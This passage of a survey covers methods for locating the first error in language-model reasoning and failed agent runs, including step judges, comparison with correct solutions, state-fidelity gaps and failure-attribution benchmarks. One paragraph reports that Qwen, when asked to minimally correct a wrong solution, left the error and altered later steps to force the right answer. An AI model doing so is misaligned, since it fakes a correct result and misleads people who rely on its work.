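Repairing only the earliest error in each solution led to a correct answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a random error and 15.2% for the error that the model had failed most often as a separate question. But the earliest error was also a better place to restart, since continuing from there without the correction succeeded 10.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% from the most-failed error. The corrections added about the same amount in both cases. Repairing the earliest error is therefore a good rule for restarting a solution, but the result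 doesn't show that the earliest error did the most damage.

The corrections can also be wrong. In an independent check of Qwen's science solutions, only 6 of the 11 corrections at confirmed errors were correct.

### Comparing a solution with other correct solutions

A step can also be compared with several correct solutions instead of a single reference. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample many solutions to the same problem and keep those with the right final answer. In the simpler of their two methods, a program looks for similar steps in each correct solution and averages the similarity scores across solutions. A step that resembles nothing in the correct solutions gets a low score.

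This allows for differences in order. One solution for the total price of some pencils and notebooks may start with the pencils and another with the notebooks, but both must include the two costs. The second method represents each solution as a network of results and the operations that connect them, and looks for parts that the correct solutions share. A step then has to fit into the calculation as well as resemble a sentence in another solution.

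In the class problem, "there are 4b girls" would probably get a low score because correct solutions would use b + 4. But a program that compares general meaning might rate the two statements as similar, since both give the number of girls in terms of b. An unusual correct step could get a low score, and a mistake could get a high one if it often appears in solutions that happen to reach the right answer. The method is also little help with problems the model never solves.

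Even imperfect step scores can help models correct their errors. Telling models which steps had low scores raised their success at self-correction by up to 13.5% compared with telling them only about the final answer.

### Asking a model to judge the finished solution

The simplest approach is to show a model the complete solution and ask which step contains the first error. This method relies on the model's judgment instead of a reference state. Researchers usually measure the model's accuracy by comparing its choice with the step that people marked as the first error.

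A correct solution to the same problem gives a judge only limited help in finding the first error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gives the example of a space station with three identical cylinders. A wrong solution calculates that each cylinder has 5 kitchens but doesn't multiply by three. It takes six steps and uses an unknown, x, whereas the reference solution takes three steps and has no unknown. A judge can tell that the final answers differ, but it can't compare the solutions line by line.

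Srivatsa and colleagues therefore asked each judge to rewrite the wrong solution first, using the reference but changing as little as possible. The table shows how often three of their six judges found the first error in 1,002 wrong solutions to school maths problems. Guessing at random would be right 18% of the time.

| Judge | Wrong solution only | With reference solution | With rewritten solution |
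|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45% | 30% | 19% |

Rewriting helped most judges, although GPT-4o improved only slightly over the original reference. Qwen got worse because it often left the original error in place and changed later steps to force the right final answer. In one example, its rewrite gave several contradictory values for the same unknown, even though Qwen could solve the problem correctly on its own. Being able to solve a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution. These judges are from 2024, so newer models may score considerably higher.

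Clearly separated steps make judging easier. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models write solutions one step at a time and then look for the first mistake in their own wrong solutions. The models either named a numbered step or quoted the faulty passage from the same text without numbers. They chose a point no later than the first error in 36% to 90% of cases with numbered steps, depending on the model, and in 17% to 67% without numbers.

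A model that always chose step 1 would score 100% on this measure, but the larger models' choices clustered around the first error. Samanta and colleagues relied on the judgment of three Claude models to locate that error, using the step that at least two of them chose, or the median if all three differed. All three chose the same step 68% of the time.

When the models retried from before the step they had blamed, they were 2.7 times as likely to reach the correct answer if this removed the first error than if the error remained. An error left in the text may have misled them again. The difference could also arise because a model may find errors more easily in problems it can almost solve.

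In these tests, the models were told that their answers were wrong. When they had to decide for themselves, they flagged 76% of wrong solutions but also 25% of correct ones. They also became worse at recognising correct answers over repeated rounds of correction, so a judge that locates errors well can still cause unnecessary changes to a correct solution.

### Where an error starts and where it becomes visible

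The class problem shows why a judge may blame the wrong step. Suppose a judge reads the solution in order and accepts step 2, "there are 4b girls", as a plausible reading of the question. Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from it, so the judge first objects at step 5, three steps after the error, because 5.6 boys can't become 6.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, add a second check to narrow this gap. As well as asking whether each step follows from what came before, they ask whether it supports the next step. The results for the class problem would be:

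| Step | Accepted on the basis of earlier text? | Supports the next step? |
|---|---|---|
| 2. There are 4b girls | Yes, if the judge misses the misreading | Yes |
| 3. 5b = 28 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. b = 5.6 | Yes | No |
| 5. There are 6 boys | No | No next step |

The additional check moves the first flag from step 5 to step 4. It can't make the first flag come later, because it only adds grounds for flagging a step. But it still doesn't flag step 2, which fully supports step 3.

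Wang and colleagues trace the error back by asking a model for up to five possible sources. They rewrite each suspected step, check whether the new version fits the surrounding text, and have a model choose the most likely source. If the later steps stay the same, this test could make the true source look less likely. For example, changing step 2 to "there are b + 4 girls" corrects the error, but the new step no longer fits "b + 4b = 28". The model's final choice has to correct for this.

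The next table compares how often this approach and a method that only reads forwards located the first error in wrong solutions, and how often each accepted correct ones. People marked the errors in the school maths solutions. For the medical reasoning, Wang and colleagues followed a procedure that inserts errors into existing solutions.

| Task and judge | Errors located: forward only | Errors located: with tracing | Correct solutions accepted: forward only | Correct solutions accepted: with tracing |
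|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 68% | 95% | 94% |
| School maths, Qwen2.5-72B | 71% | 77% | 97% | 91% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-32B | 28% | 40% | 82% | 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-72B | 29% | 38% | 80% | 72% |

Tracing located more errors in three of these four comparisons, but it also rejected more correct solutions. The larger gain in medicine is consistent with the idea that tracing helps when a wrong step still sounds plausible, and so are the results of a test with repeated addition. In that test, tracing scored slightly lower than forward reading on the smallest problems (98.4% against 99.4%) but higher on the largest (56.5% against 46.6%), where an error could affect many later sums.

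Srivatsa and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of error. Judges tended to place misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred, as in the class problem, but showed no such tendency when they misplaced calculation errors. A tester who relies on a judge should therefore be most cautious about errors in interpreting the task, because the steps that follow may contain no errors of their own.

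### Agents whose actions still work

In an agent run, a wrong belief can stay hidden even longer. Suppose a travel-booking agent misreads a request for a Thursday flight as Tuesday. It searches for flights, chooses an available seat and pays with the right card. Each action is valid and the airline's system accepts it, but the booking is for the wrong day.

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, measure this by comparing two states after each action. One is the state that the agent's log implies, including its progress, its beliefs about the environment and its next goal. The other comes from the benchmark's own records, such as a simulator or database. They don't ask the agent what it believes. A fixed procedure extracts the implied state from the log, and the difference between the two states gives a fidelity score from 0 to 1. They then calculate:

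gap = action validity − fidelity

Action validity is 1 if the action is allowed at that point and 0 if it isn't. If the travel agent makes a valid booking while its state has a fidelity of 0.3, the gap is 0.7.

On τ-bench Airline, a set of customer-service tasks, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68. Since validity can't exceed 1, average fidelity was at most 0.38, even though the agents were still taking valid actions. The gap was larger, 0.857, for the intermediate conclusions agents drew in GAIA, a test of research and everyday assistant tasks. But GAIA provides a correct final answer rather than a full record of the correct state at every step, so an unfinished or unusual line of research might look more mistaken than it is. The airline result is more reliable because a database records the bookings.

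The extraction procedure can also make mistakes, and an agent may have information that doesn't appear in its log. A tester could check for such information by copying the conversation after an action and asking the copy for the current state. The answer never enters the original run, although the copy's context still includes the agent's earlier words and actions.

After the states diverge, the agent may recover. In the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, agents left an incorrect belief state with probability 0.97, but also left a successful one with probability 0.82. In τ-bench Retail, errors came in longer bursts than independent mistakes would produce. The first divergence is therefore a useful place to start, but a tester also needs to check how long it lasted and whether it affected the outcome.

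### Finding the step that caused an agent to fail

After a run fails, a developer may want to know which action to fix. The 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains logs from failed multi-agent runs. A judge has to name the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, the earliest step at which correcting a single action would have made the run succeed.

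The decisive step can differ from the first error. An agent may make a harmless mistake early on and then a later one that ruins the result. A run may have no decisive step if it contains two fatal mistakes and correcting one wouldn't prevent the other.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, tested AgentLocate on the benchmark. A judge model proposes an agent and a step as the source of the error, and three copies of the same model, each with a different prompt, review the proposal. The judge is trained on their comments and then examines new logs. The table compares AgentLocate with the original method on runs by automatically designed groups of agents, when the judge sees the whole log at once.

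| Judge | Original method: agent | Original method: step | AgentLocate: agent | AgentLocate: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 19% | 69% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 24% | 55% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 17% | 50% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12% | 62% | 31% |

Even the best-scoring judge missed the decisive step in most runs. The percentages imply a test set of only 42 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for 38% is about 25% to 53%. Small differences between methods or judges are therefore unreliable. All four judges are old models by late-2026 standards, and a current model might do much better.

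Some of the labels are debatable. In one failed run, several agents had to estimate earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly failed to find a price, and another then used an assumed figure. In the benchmark, the decisive mistake is the assumed figure. But the run might have succeeded if the first agent had found the price, in which case its failed search would be the decisive mistake under the definition, because it came earlier.

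Judges often blamed agents that check results or retrieve web pages. Xia and colleagues suggest this is because earlier mistakes become visible there, the same problem as in the class example. But these agents were also among the most common true causes of failure, so blaming them often may be partly reasonable.

AgentLocate's judge only predicts what would happen after a correction. Changing an action and rerunning the agents would be a more direct test, but one change can alter every later message and tool result. The tester also has to restore the files and databases to their earlier state, as Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment with saved values showed. AgenTracer, which uses such reruns, took 6,752 seconds on the benchmark's harder, hand-designed systems, compared with 315 for AgentLocate. It was also less accurate at finding the decisive step in the 42-run test.

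### Choosing a method

A tester can narrow the choice of methods by checking what is available for comparison. In the table, n is the number of steps and m is the number of samples.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-state probing | Text replies and a program that computes each state | n queries | The first wrong report of the state |
| Program that checks written steps | Visible work and rules that a program can apply | One run | The first written step that breaks the rules |
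| Forced early answers | Ability to cut off the reasoning, and the correct final answer | Up to n short replies | The point at which the answer changes |
| Sampled endings | Ability to restart partway, and the correct final answer | About m × n endings, or m × log₂(n) with binary search | The step after which success becomes less likely |
| Comparison with correct solutions | Complete solutions and the correct final answer | m solutions and their comparisons | Steps that correct solutions don't share |
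| Judge of a finished solution | The written solution | One long query, or more if the judge traces errors back | The step that the judge considers wrong |
| Comparison of an agent's log with its environment | The full log and records of the true state | One run, plus the work of building the extraction procedure | The first point at which the implied and true states differ |
| Judge of a failed agent run | The full log | One or more long queries, plus any training | The agent and step that the judge blames |
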